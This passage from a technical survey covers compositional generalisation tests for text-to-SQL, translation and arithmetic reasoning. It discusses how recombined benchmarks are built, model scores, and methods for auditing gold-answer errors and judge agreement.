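Describing CG-SUB-T as in-distribution is questionable. Under the definition of compositional generalisation, a familiar main clause and a familiar condition form a new combination if they never appeared together in training. Gan and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" more narrowly, to mean that the mix of easy and hard queries differs from Spider's. Substitution keeps that mix roughly the same, while appending shifts it towards harder queries. Rai and colleagues likewise classify CG-APP as testing compositional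 generalisation because its questions are much longer than Spider's. CG-SUB-T is the cleaner test in one respect, because CG-SUB changes the combination of clauses but keeps the length about the same, whereas CG-APP changes both. However, some CG-SUB-T questions, like the substitutions about writers, have queries that a model has already seen.

### What the filters leave untested

The coherence filter removes combinations that link different nouns. "Singers" and "in year 2014 or 2015" could form a sensible question if someone added "who performed in concerts", but the program can only join clauses with "and" or "or". In the accepted questions, therefore, each clause already makes its relation to the noun clear. A model can do well on them without having to infer how two tables relate when no clause it has seen expresses that relation.

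The complexity limits exclude the most complex queries people might ask, and how much this matters depends on how common such queries are. Li, Mimno and Jo (2026), in *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, counted features in 20,489 queries over 376 databases. The average query used 1.73 tables and 0.11 subqueries, and the median query had no subquery, which suggests that a limit of one subquery excludes little. The largest counts were 27 tables and 7 subqueries. However, more than half of the queries come from Spider, so the counts reflect what Spider's annotators wrote more than what people ask in general.

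Gan and colleagues found that, even with these limits, Spider-CG contains query structures that do not occur in Spider, such as a condition on a single column joined by "or" to a condition on a count. A model that can handle each clause in such a question may never have produced a query of that form, and they warn that this may lower scores.

Recombination also cannot introduce anything that the source data lack. Yu and colleagues required their annotators to cover a fixed list of SQL features for every database, from WHERE and ORDER BY to UNION and nested queries. The list does not include window functions, which calculate values such as a row's rank among other rows. *GLARE* (2026), which describes a system for asking questions about how a machine learning model behaves, reports that its text-to-SQL model scored 100% on chains of several familiar filters. The model scored 0% on window functions,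 CASE expressions (which choose a value according to a condition) and complex HAVING conditions, none of which appeared in its training data. The chains resemble the questions in CG-APP, where each part is familiar and only the chain is new. The model's perfect score on them did not reveal that it would fail on the other features.

Spider-CG does not record how far each generated question is from the training questions, either. Li and colleagues propose a measure that could supply this. They treat a query as a set of decisions, such as which column to return or which rows to keep, and compare two queries with

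α = shared decisions / all distinct decisions in the two queries

Suppose the source query makes two decisions, M1 and C1, and each added condition is one more decision. A substituted query, M1 + C2, and its source share one of their three distinct decisions, so α is 1/3. An appended query, M1 + C1 + C2, shares two of three with the source, so α is 2/3. By this measure the appended question is closer to its source, although it is longer and belongs to the subset that Gan and colleagues call out-of-distribution. The substituted questions about writers have an α of 1 with one of their sources, because the queries are identical. CG-SUB therefore mixes questions at very different distances from the training data.

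Li and colleagues build their tests by asking a language model to rewrite an existing question so that roughly a quarter, a half or three quarters of its logic is new. The model may borrow that logic from a held-out question about the same database. Since the model rewrites the whole question, it can supply words that connect two different nouns, which Gan and colleagues' program cannot do. But the clauses no longer keep their human wording, so a model under test may not have seen them before. Li and colleagues also rely on language models to check each new gold answer, and the models they tested included the two that wrote the questions.

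## Recombination in dialogue, translation and arithmetic

In Spider-CG, the gold answer is easy to produce because each question clause is paired with its own piece of the query. But a Chinese translation does not keep its phrases in the English order, and changing one number in an arithmetic problem changes the answer in a way that depends on the rest of the problem. Researchers who substitute and append in these tasks have had to get gold answers another way or do without them.

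### Dialogue: editing the previous query

The longer Spider-CG questions put a complex request into one sentence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Exploring the Compositional Generalization in Context Dependent Text-to-SQL Parsing* that people rarely do this, and usually start with a simple question and add to it. The existing datasets SPARC and CoSQL contain such conversations, with an SQL query for each question. Liu and colleagues treated each follow-up question as an edit to the previous query, and recombined the edits.

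The first step was to remove follow-up questions that make sense on their own. A program kept a question only if its query used a table or column name that appeared earlier in the conversation but not in the question itself. This left 4,270 training questions from SPARC and 2,347 from CoSQL. The program then compared each query with its predecessor, extracted the parts that differed, and replaced the names in them with placeholders. This produced 409 edit templates for SPARC and 191 for CoSQL. Most involve WHERE, and many involve ORDER BY or GROUP BY.

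The program made each new item by filling an edit template with names from another database and applying it to a different query. Adding a condition works like appending, and swapping a column works like substitution. Liu and colleagues kept a result only if the query's template and the edit's template both occurred in training but never together. This produced 5,958 new queries for SPARC and 2,594 for CoSQL.

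At this point each item had a gold answer but no question. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a T5 model on the training data and used it to write each question from the edit, the previous query and the previous question. Human experts then filtered and revised the output, leaving 372 questions in SPARC-CG and 267 in CoSQL-CG, although the paper's table of statistics lists 167 for CoSQL-CG. The original development sets contain only 31 and 14 questions that meet the same condition.

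Gan and colleagues joined human-written clauses and derived the query, whereas Liu and colleagues joined SQL and derived the question. In their test, therefore, only the SQL templates are sure to be familiar to the model, and the wording may be new. Joining SQL directly can also produce a wrong gold answer. One published example asks which nations are US territories, and then for the surface areas of those that became independent in 1975 or 1278. The gold query has these conditions:

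```
WHERE GovernmentForm = "US Territory"
AND IndepYear = 1975 OR IndepYear = 1278
```

SQL applies AND before OR, so this query returns every country that became independent in 1278, whether or not it is a US territory. The last two conditions need brackets around them.

Liu and colleagues tested eight text-to-SQL systems by exact match, which compares the parts of a predicted query with those of the gold query. The table shows three of the systems.

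| System | Original SPARC | SPARC, familiar combinations | SPARC-CG, new combinations | Original CoSQL | CoSQL, familiar combinations | CoSQL-CG, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIC with BERT-Large | 55.3% | 63.4% | 18.9% | 45.2% | 52.3% | 13.3% |
| LGESQL with STAR | 66.9% | 75.4% | 25.8% | 59.7% | 68.4% | 26.3% |
| RASAT with T5-3B | 66.7% | 75.8% | 22.0% | 58.8% | 67.9% | 20.4% |

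These three systems scored between 39 and 54 points lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. Some of the gap may come from the wording. The familiar combinations come from the original datasets, where people wrote the questions, while T5 wrote the first drafts of the questions with new combinations. One of the published questions reads "How many abandoned are in HUS?", where HUS is a code for a dog breed. Liu and colleagues also found that most errors involved the edit itself, and few came only from forgetting the earlier conversation.

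### Translation: new phrases in familiar sentences

Li, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *On Compositional Generalization of Neural Machine Translation*, built an English–Chinese dataset called CoGnition. They removed other sources of difficulty so that they could attribute errors to new combinations. They took short stories about daily life and kept only sentences of up to 20 words made entirely from the 2,000 most frequent words. A public translation engine translated the resulting 216,246 sentences, and professional translators corrected the output.

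For the test, Li and colleagues combined common words and short modifiers into 2,160 phrases, such as "the smart lawyer" and "the dirty car he liked". Fewer than 1% of these phrases occur in the training data. They substituted each phrase, a piece smaller than a clause, for one of the same grammatical type in five training sentences, which gave 10,800 test sentences.

A program could not assemble the gold translations from translated pieces, partly because Chinese puts the equivalent of "he liked" before "the dog". So Li and colleagues again used the translation engine and human correction. Every new sentence needed a translator, whereas one annotated clause in Spider-SS can serve many generated questions.

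BLEU, the usual score for translation, measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with a reference translation, so it can hide the error the test is meant to detect. The trained model translated "peanut butter on the ball" as peanut butter on the field, and the sentence still scored 61.4, compared with 69.58 for the model on ordinary test sentences. Li and colleagues therefore asked translators to judge only the new phrase. The compound translation error rate is the share of these phrases translated wrongly.

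The model, a standard transformer, got 27.31% of the phrases wrong when each sentence counted separately. When a phrase counted as a failure if any of its five translations was wrong, the rate was 61.62%. If only the phrase mattered, the two figures would be equal. If errors fell at random across sentences, the second would be about 80%:

1 − (1 − 0.2731)⁵ ≈ 0.80

The real figure lies between the two. Some phrases are harder than others, but the surrounding sentence also affects whether the model gets a phrase right, even though it saw that sentence frame in training.

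The error rate rose with phrase length, from 4.50% for a determiner and a noun to 13.72% for phrases of three parts and 36.63% for the longest ones. Adding an adjective raised it by only 2.66 points, while adding a modifier such as "he liked" raised it by 19.78 points, largely because the model then had to change the word order. Phrases that occurred between one and ten times in training had an error rate of 5.00%, and more frequent ones had no errors. Only about 20 of the 2,160 phrases occurred in training at all, so this comparison is limited evidence.

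Zheng and Lapata (2021), in *Disentangled Sequence to Sequence Learning for Compositional Generalization*, offer an explanation for the influence of context. They used a small artificial task with two relations to identify in a string of symbols. A network trained to identify only the second relation got every new combination right, but when it was trained on both, accuracy on the second fell to about 55%. They argue that the network's representation of one part includes information about its neighbours, so a new neighbour disrupts it. A translation model that processes the source sentence again before producing each word generalised better on CoGnition.

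### Translation without a gold answer

In *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021) joined two English sentences with "and", a form of appending, and had a model translate the result into Dutch. They then changed the first sentence and had the model translate the new pair. If the model handles the parts separately, its translation of the second sentence should stay the same, so its earlier output can take the place of a reference translation.

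A mild version of the test changed one noun in the first sentence, and a stronger version replaced the whole sentence. The table gives the share of cases in which the translation of the second sentence stayed the same.

| Second sentence | Change to the first sentence | Model trained on about 1 million sentence pairs | Model trained on 69 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from a template | one noun | 81% | 92% |
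| Generated from a template | whole sentence | 53% | 82% |
| Taken from real text | one noun | 58% | 72% |
| Taken from real text | whole sentence | 25% | 47% |

Even the model with the most training data changed its translation of a real sentence more than half the time when a different sentence came before it. Dankers and colleagues also replaced a single noun within a sentence, expecting only that word to change in the translation, apart from the Dutch article "de" or "het". With the full training data, translations of template sentences with a new noun in the subject met this standard 84% of the time.

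Some changes in translation are not mistakes. Dankers and colleagues annotated 900 inconsistent pairs from these tests and a related one on synonyms. Among the pairs from the joining and noun tests, 40% contained an error in one of the translations, 38% were acceptable rephrasings, 16% reflected an ambiguity in the English and 6% differed only in formatting. Context can also justify a different translation. For example, after "She hated bananas", the "dates" in "she liked dates" are probably fruit.

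The test also misses some errors, because a model that mistranslates the second sentence in the same way both times gets full marks for consistency. However, this kind of test works on ordinary text, while CoGnition had to exclude most ambiguous words and complex sentences to make its translations easy to judge.

### Arithmetic: passing an answer to the next problem

GSM8K is a set of primary-school word problems that many language models now solve almost perfectly. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) paired GSM8K test problems to make 1,200 new ones, called compositional GSM. They appended one problem to another and substituted the answer to the first, X, for a number in the second.

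In their example, there are 27 unicorns in the world, a third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. There are 27 ÷ 3 = 9 Scottish unicorns, and X, the number of females among them, is 6. In the next problem, Peter's locker holds X cubic inches, a quarter as much as Zack's, and Zack's is half as big as Timothy's. So Zack's locker holds 24 cubic inches and Timothy's holds 48.

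Hosseini and colleagues got the gold answers by running code. Each GSM8K problem already had a solution written as a short program, so they replaced the old number with X and ran the program again. They chose pairs whose new answer was a positive whole number close to the old one, because larger or stranger numbers could have made the problem harder. They also checked doubtful questions by hand.

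A model will do worse on pairs than on single problems even if joining them adds no difficulty, because it has two chances to make a mistake. To allow for this, Hosseini and colleagues define the reasoning gap as

Δ = S_comp − S₁ × S₂

Here S_comp is the accuracy on pairs, S₁ the accuracy on the first problems alone, and S₂ the accuracy on the second problems alone, with X already filled in. The product S₁ × S₂ is the expected accuracy on pairs if success on one problem is independent of success on the other. A negative Δ means the model does worse than this.

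Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, give figures for a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, on similar chains of GSM8K problems. It solved 82.79% of single problems. Using that figure for both problems, the expected accuracy on pairs is 0.8279 × 0.8279 = 68.54%, but the model scored 35.06%. The gap is

Δ = 35.06 − 68.54 = −33.48 points

The model's score was about 48 points lower on pairs of problems than on single problems. About 14 of those points would be expected from having to solve two problems, and the other 33 come from combining them.

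Hosseini and colleagues found that cheaper models had gaps 2 to 12 times as large as those of more expensive models from the same companies, even when their GSM8K scores were similar. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-IT, a specialised mathematics model, solved over 80% of a set of competition-level problems but under 60% of the paired primary-school problems.

The models were about as accurate on the modified second problems as on the originals, so memorised test answers do not explain the gap. Placing an unrelated problem before the second one did little harm. But when the second problem needed the first one's answer, many models got it wrong even after finding X correctly. Some also made mistakes on the first problem because another followed it, overlooking details such as the word "each".

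### Arithmetic: choosing between branches

*Scheherazade* (Miner, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) links two GSM8K problems with an if-then statement. In one example, the first problem gives facts about some siblings which imply that Jackson is 4. In the second problem, Joseph takes care of 12 dogs if Jackson is exactly 5, and 10 dogs otherwise. Each dog takes half an hour a day, and the question is how many hours Joseph spends on them in a week. Jackson is not 5, so there are 10 dogs and the answer is 35.

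The program chooses at random whether the condition is true, but always puts the original opening of the second problem on the branch that a correct solver will take. The gold answer therefore stays the same as in GSM8K. A model could guess the right branch half the time without solving the siblings problem, so the grader also looks for the answers to the earlier problems in the chain.

These are forward chains. In a backward chain, the condition at the start of the first problem depends on the answer to a later one, and the final question is about the first problem, so a model has to solve the later problems before the first. Miner and colleagues tested chains of up to ten problems.

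| Model | One problem | Two, forward | Ten, forward | Two, backward | Ten, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.6% | 28.0% | 15.6% | 87.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 92.0% | 50.0% | 97.0% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.1% | 26.8% | 0.5% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 96.0% | 81.5% | 98.0% | 92.5% |

OpenAI's o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering, did far better than the others on long chains. Claude's forward scores fall by 70 points when a second problem is linked to the first, then barely change, at 28.0%, 30.2% and 27.4% for two, three and four problems. Errors that build up along a chain would produce a steadier decline, so much of the initial drop may come from how the problems are linked or how the grader parses the answers.

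### Arithmetic: adding a condition that breaks the problem

Gan and colleagues' filters are meant to remove combinations that make no sense. Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, create such combinations on purpose and make "this cannot be solved" the correct response. One of their original problems asks for the solution of x² + x = 3. The altered version asks for the integer solution, which does not exist because the solutions are (−1 ± √13)/2. The researchers wrote these traps by hand, so they knew each gold answer in advance.

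They also tested the added knowledge separately, in this case by asking whether √13 is an integer. A model that can solve the original equation and answer this question has both parts it needs for the trap problem. They scored each model by dividing its accuracy on the trap problems by its accuracy on the originals. GPT-4 scored 51.2% and the web version of o1-preview scored 77.4%. A group of 43 university students scored 85.9%, although each student saw only one trap problem. Claude 3 Opus's accuracy on the trap problems rose from 19.0% to 40.7% when the prompt warned that a problem might have no solution, so part of the failure came from assuming every problem has an answer.

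### Longer chains and newer models

Competition problems do not usually come with a program that can recalculate the answer. *R-Horizon* (2025) solves this by adjusting the link instead of the problem. Suppose the first answer is a, and the next problem contains the number m. The prompt replaces m with a variable and defines that variable as

f(x) = x + (m − a)

where x is the model's answer to the first problem. If a is 6 and m is 10, the model has to add 4 to its answer. A correct answer gives back the original 10, so the second problem and its gold answer do not change, while a wrong answer passes a wrong number on. The model gets credit only if it solves every problem in the chain.

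The researchers tested 25 reasoning models on mathematics, programming and web search. The table shows results for two of them on chains of problems from AIME, a demanding American school competition. The expected scores are approximate and come from raising the accuracy on single problems to the fifth power.

| Model and problems | One problem | Five, expected | Five, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 72% | 69.2% |
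| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 67% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 51% | 24.6% |

The Qwen model came within 3 points of its expected score on the 2024 problems and fell 38 points short on the 2025 ones. The gap therefore depends heavily on which problems go into the chains, even for the same model. Most errors occurred inside individual problems, and few models failed when adding the offset. But many stopped before the end of the chain, and they tended to use too much of their reasoning on the early problems.

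Practice on chains reduces the gap. Motwani and colleagues trained their small model on GSM8K chains that gradually grew from one problem to five. Its accuracy on pairs rose from 35.06% to 58.51%, while its accuracy on single problems rose only from 82.79% to 85.97%. By the formula above, the gap shrank from −33 points to about −15. Training for equally long on single problems left the gap at about −38. They conclude that solving a chain takes skills that a model does not learn from single problems, such as keeping track of intermediate results. A model that has trained on chains may also have learned the format of the test, so a high score no longer shows how well it would solve chains without that practice.

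Models also struggle to combine different kinds of reasoning. *AgentCoMa* (2025) tests questions that join a commonsense step with an arithmetic step. Models averaged 51% accuracy on the combined questions, and the average compositionality gap, the shortfall compared with the separate steps, was 29%. Most failures occurred on questions where the same model could solve both steps separately. The gap was as large for reasoning models as for models without that training, whereas o1-preview did have an advantage on if-then chains.

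*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) works in the opposite direction, dividing hard mathematics problems into intermediate steps, or milestones. In 33–48% of cases, depending on the model, it passed the milestone test but could not solve the whole problem, even when the prompt supplied a solution outline and the milestone answers. This was the most common kind of gap for every model tested. The models included DeepSeek-V3.1, gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.3-70B, which date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures do not describe the strongest models of late 2026.

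## Checking that generated questions are complete and make sense

Spider-CG's filters reject bad combinations automatically. To check the quality of the remaining questions, Gan and colleagues had a person judge a sample by two criteria.

The information criterion requires a question to contain everything needed to derive its gold answer, in this case a NatSQL query. "List the farms in ascending order" is fluent, but it would fail the criterion if its gold query sorted by the total number of horses.

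The reasonableness criterion requires a question to be logical, fluent and easy to understand. A request for the titles of books "who have written more than one book" fails this criterion, although no information is missing.

The filters are meant to stop both kinds of failure, so the manual check measures the failures they miss. Both criteria compare the question with its NatSQL, but they don't cover the next step, in which a program converts the NatSQL to executable SQL.

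### One judge and 2,000 questions

Gan and colleagues drew 2,000 examples at random from the 45,599 in Spider-CG. A computer science graduate with good knowledge of text-to-SQL read them and found around 99% acceptable. The standard error of that figure is

√(0.99 × 0.01 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0022

or about 0.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 98.6% to 99.4%. Spider-CG as a whole would then contain between about 260 and 660 unacceptable questions. The sample is large enough, and the weak points of the check lie elsewhere.

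One is how little "acceptable" demands. Gan and colleagues warn that acceptable questions may contain grammatical errors and may even be meaningless. Their example is "Show the name of employees named Mark Young?", with this gold query:

```
SELECT name FROM employee WHERE name = 'Mark Young'
```

The question contains everything the query needs, but it also contains the answer. It can still show whether a model attaches a condition to a main clause, but it is useless as a real question. If the company has exactly one Mark Young, a query that just prints his name would return the right result. A filter could catch these cases by rejecting any query whose conditions already fix the value of its only output column. Gan and colleagues do not describe a rule like this or say how many such questions the judge accepted.

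The other weak point is that only one judge assessed the questions. If two people judge the same questions separately, how often they agree shows whether the criteria are clear enough for different people to apply in the same way. With one judge, readers cannot tell whether questions passed because they were good or because the judge was lenient. Gan and colleagues were more careful with the clause labels, which two annotators assigned independently.

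Competent judges do disagree about this kind of material. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, had two PhD students decide whether the gold query answered the question in 298 tasks from the BIRD benchmark. The students agreed on 86.24% of the tasks and differed on the other 41, which two professors then settled. Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

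where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The students' kappa was about 0.73. More than half of these tasks had faulty gold answers, so they were probably harder to judge than an average Spider-CG question.

In *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), a benchmark in which the system can ask the user for clarification, ten experts reviewed 300 sampled items and accepted 97.3%. This acceptance rate depends less on one person's standards than Spider-CG's does, but it does not show whether two experts would judge the same item the same way. Measuring that agreement requires some reviewers to read the same items.

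### Good questions with wrong gold queries

About 5% of the acceptable examples have a NatSQL query that does not convert to correct SQL. Gan and colleagues suggest that a better database design or an improved converter would solve this. Until then, the share of examples with both an acceptable question and a correct SQL query is

0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94

In the sample, that means 1,980 questions are acceptable. About 99 of these have a wrong SQL query and about 1,881 pass both tests, so roughly 6% rather than 1% of the examples have some fault.

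The appended questions from the development set, CG-APP-D, are the hardest part of Spider-CG, and there are 3,237 of them. If the same rates apply, about

3,237 × 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 160

have an acceptable question and a wrong gold query. A model that answered all of these correctly could lose about 5 points for it. A model that writes NatSQL and relies on the same converter can make the same mistake and get the mark.

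The figure of 160 is rough because the 5% comes from Spider-CG as a whole, and the converter may fail more often on appended queries, which are more complex. CG-APP-D makes up 7.1% of Spider-CG, so a random sample of 2,000 would include about 142 of its questions. At a 5% failure rate, about 7 of those would have faulty queries. That result would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 10%, or between 80 and 320 wrong gold queries.

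### Why the sample should cover each pattern

A program that generates questions repeats the same mistake every time a faulty rule applies, so its errors tend to concentrate in certain patterns of recombination, whereas mistakes in handwritten questions are scattered. Suppose that 1% of Spider-CG, or 456 questions, joined a condition on rows to a condition on groups with "or", and that half of those had a wrong query. A random sample of 2,000 questions would contain about 20 of them, 10 with wrong queries. These errors would lower the share of correct questions in the sample by only half a percentage point, which would be easy to miss, but they would make scores on that pattern nearly worthless.

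Stratified sampling avoids this. The researcher divides the questions into patterns and draws a fixed number from each. With 20 patterns and 100 questions from each, the judge still reads 2,000 questions, but now sees about 50 faults in 100 for the bad pattern. The overall rate is then a weighted average,

p = Σ (N_h / N) · p_h

where N_h is the number of questions with pattern h, N is the total, and p_h is the share of acceptable questions in the sample from that pattern. The weights matter because the sample contains far more of the rare patterns than the full set does.

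Useful divisions for Spider-CG would be whether the example was made by substitution or appending, whether it uses "and" or "or", which type of clause moved, and whether the query involves grouping or a subquery. Sampling this way usually makes the overall estimate a little less precise than simple random sampling would, but this matters little because the interval for the 99% is already narrow.

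### Expert filtering in SPARC-CG

Liu and colleagues, who recombined edits to queries in conversations, had experts review every candidate instead of a sample. Of 5,958 candidates for SPARC-CG, 372 (6.2%) remained. CoSQL-CG had 2,594 candidates, and two different counts of those that remained have been published, 167 and 267. The lower count, a survival rate of 6.4%, is probably right, because the table that contains it lists 471 questions in total, 207 of them with familiar combinations, and adding 267 to 207 would exceed that total.

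The experts first removed queries that nobody would plausibly need. One rejected query counted the entries in a table of matches and then sorted the result by the winner's age, even though a count returns only one row. They then revised the questions the T5 model had written. Two experts double-checked the results for consistency, but Liu and colleagues report neither an agreement figure nor how many candidates failed for each reason.

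The 6% survival rate and Spider-CG's 99% measure different things. Gan and colleagues counted acceptable questions after running their automatic filters, and their questions consist of human-written clauses. Liu and colleagues started from templates filled with sampled table and column names, so they had far more nonsense to remove.

Some faulty items remained after experts filtered the set. Liu and colleagues print four test items that models got wrong. One is the question about US territories, whose gold query lacks brackets. Another asks which dogs have been abandoned "in a breed code that contains many dogs". Its gold query keeps breeds with at least one abandoned dog, a condition that excludes nothing because breeds with none are already missing from the list. Nobody could derive "at least one" from "many", so the question fails the information criterion. These four items are not a fair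 sample of the whole set, because models are more likely to fail an item whose gold answer is faulty.

### Audits of answers that people wrote

Recombined questions also inherit faults from their source. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 27% of the 1,034 questions in Spider's development set, the source of Spider-CG's development subsets, have an annotation error. They had four language models write a query for each question and combined the results with 44 small automatic rules to decide which gold answers to flag. The system flagged 31.4% of them. On 200 questions that people had checked, it caught 93% of the errors and wrongly flagged 9% of the correct answers. If e is the true error rate, then

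0.314 = 0.93e + 0.09(1 − e)

and e is about 0.27, with a 95% interval from 21% to 33%.

The annotators of Spider-SS corrected the errors they noticed, but nobody has counted how many they missed, and some kinds are easy to miss. *SQLoom* (2026) lists the problems that its researchers confirmed in Spider. In 163 cases, the comparison of results rejected a correct prediction. In 108, the question did not make clear which columns to return, and the gold query returned too many or too few. In 31, the logic of the query contradicted the question. A judge who reads a question beside its query and asks whether they fit would easily notice only the last kind. The judge would accept a question that fits a second query equally well.

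Several teams have audited BIRD, whose questions come with a short hint about the data. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026), a language model reviewed a subset called Mini-Dev, and experts verified its reports and looked for similar errors. *MCI-SQL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) corrected the development set in three rounds of annotation, cross-review and inspection. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026), experts corrected about 2,500 training examples with help from a language model. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) used only a language model for its audit.

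| Audit | Part of BIRD | Who decided | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* | development set | language model | 10.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | development set | people | 26.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 200 development questions | people | 34.0% |
| Jin and Zhu | Mini-Dev, 498 questions | language model, then people | 52.8% |
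| Zhu and Choi | about 2,500 training questions | people, with a language model | 61.1% |

The rates differ so much mainly because the auditors counted different things. The highest figure includes faults in questions and hints, while 52.1% of the queries in the same data are wrong. Zhu and Choi's experts also used a checklist, with items such as whether a query returns all rows that tie for first place.

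Many errors are clear-cut. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) found 27 wrong gold queries and 16 ambiguous questions among 106 BIRD questions about finance. One wrong query returns the youngest person instead of the oldest. A second annotator who had not seen the first labels confirmed 23 of the 27, and the kappa was 0.86.

Language models are usually right when they report such errors, but they can miss most of them. In Zhu and Choi's project, 90.6% of the errors that the model reported were real, but it found only 24.5% of all errors. Jin and Zhu, using the same kind of reviewer, found 85.7% of the errors that another team had already listed. The share found therefore depends heavily on how thorough the list of known errors is, and a low error rate from a language model alone is weak evidence that a benchmark has few errors.

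### What corrections do to scores

Jin and Zhu took 100 questions from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them and ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on both versions. Twelve systems improved and four got worse. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the two previous leaders fell to seventh and eleventh. Another system gained slightly but dropped nine places because others gained more. The rank correlation between the systems' rankings on the two versions was 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With only 100 questions and several systems close together, small changes in score can move a system several places, but CHESS's 19-point rise is too large to be noise.

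The corrections helped CHESS because many of its answers had been right but marked wrong. Its mark went from wrong to right on 12 questions where the researchers changed only the gold query. In 11 of them, its original query already agreed with the corrected one. In five, the annotators had forgotten DISTINCT, the SQL keyword that stops a count from including the same item twice. SFT CodeS-15B, a fine-tuned model that fell from 56% to 52%, lost two marks because it had left out DISTINCT just as the annotators had.

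Models can learn such habits in training. Zhu and Choi trained a model on uncorrected BIRD data, and it used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of 30 problems that needed it. Tests that recombine training questions are particularly at risk, because the same wrong label can occur in both training and test. A model that repeats the error is then marked correct. If the test's makers correct the label only in the test, the model is marked wrong for an answer it learned in training.

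Researchers' corrections can also favour their own system. Wang and colleagues found BIRD's errors while evaluating their own system, which beat the systems they compared it with by 8.47 points on their corrected version of the dataset. Researchers who look for faults where their own system fails will find more of the faults that lower its score. An audit by people with no system in the comparison is more convincing.

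Zhou and colleagues calculated how large a gap between two systems has to be before errors in the gold answers can no longer explain it. If e of N gold answers are wrong, and each correction could move the gap by up to 2/N independently of the others, then the gap must exceed

1.645 × 2√e / N

to be reliable at the 95% level. With their estimate of 564 wrong answers among BIRD's 1,534 development questions, this comes to 5.09 points, and the top system is not reliably better than any of the next 20. The calculation assumes the largest possible effect for each correction, so the true threshold may be lower.

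For CG-APP-D, with 160 wrong answers in 3,237, the same formula gives a threshold of only 1.3 points. But the errors in a generated test are not independent, because many questions share a clause or a conversion rule. If the wrong answers came in groups of ten that a model gets all right or all wrong, the threshold would be √10 times as high, or about 4 points.

### A checking procedure

The automatic filters come first, with an added rule for questions like the one about Mark Young. A program should then convert every query to SQL and run it, which takes little enough computation to do for the whole set. *BIRD-History* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark in which a language model recombines fragments of existing SQL. Queries that failed to run, returned nothing or returned only missing values or zeros were rejected if up to three attempts at repair did not fix them.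 The rule against empty results would catch a request for cars with more than 4 and fewer than 3 cylinders, which Spider-CG's filters allow.

Zhu and Choi's checklist also covers whether every condition in a question constrains the result. A program can test this by removing one condition at a time and rerunning the query. If the result doesn't change, as with the "many dogs" condition, a person should look at the question, because the condition may be sound but have no effect on the rows in this particular database.

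A query can run and still be wrong, but the program can also check a combined query by generating a separate query for each condition and comparing the answers. For example, a request might ask for writers who have written more than one book and published one that costs more than 40. Its answer should contain exactly the writers who appear in the answers to both single-condition queries. This comparison would reveal a converted query that wrongly counts only the expensive books. If "or" joins the conditions, the answer should contain every writer from either list. The program has to compare the identifiers of whatever the conditions describe, here the writers. The test does not work for sorts, and it misses a wrong clause label because all three queries would share it.

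Two judges should then read a stratified sample independently. They should judge separately whether the question is complete, whether it is reasonable and whether the SQL is correct, so that they don't overlook a faulty query because the question is sound. Each judge should decide what the question asks for before looking at the gold query. Zhu and Choi's experts worked in a similar order, examining each example before they read the language model's report. A third person can settle disagreements. A second person should also check each correction, since 16.2% of the first corrections in Zhu and Choi's project failed the next expert's check.

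Some questions have more than one right answer. According to *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), the maintainers of Spider 2.0, a harder successor to Spider, found this in many of their tasks after release and had to keep updating the evaluation. The judges should either reword such a question or record every acceptable query, as *NL2SQLBench* (2026) recommends.

The published agreement figure should come from before any discussion. Kappa alone can mislead when almost every question is acceptable. Suppose two judges read 2,000 questions, both accept 1,970, both reject 10, and each rejects 10 that the other accepts. They agree on 99%, but two judges who each accepted 99% at random would agree on 98.02%, so

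κ = (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.49

This looks mediocre for judges who differed on 20 questions in 2,000. Gwet's AC1 instead estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of accepted questions. Here chance agreement is 0.0198 and AC1 is 0.99. *BIRD-History* chose AC1 for this reason and reported 0.82 for its three annotators, who agreed fully on 80% of decisions. But AC1 can look high even when the judges agree on few of the bad questions. In the example, each judge rejected 20 questions, and only 10 of those were the same. The full table of counts shows this in only four numbers.

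In a random sample of 2,000 examples from Spider-CG, each faulty question the judges find represents about 23 in the full set, so deleting only those in the sample would leave most of the faulty questions in place. The researcher has to find the rule that produced them, change it, generate the questions again and draw a new sample.

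## What models score, and how much is due to difficulty

In 2022 Gan and colleagues tested several competitive open-source text-to-SQL systems on Spider-CG. They trained each system on Spider's 7,000 training questions or on the Spider-SS version of them, then scored it on Spider's 1,034 development questions and the four subsets of Spider-CG.

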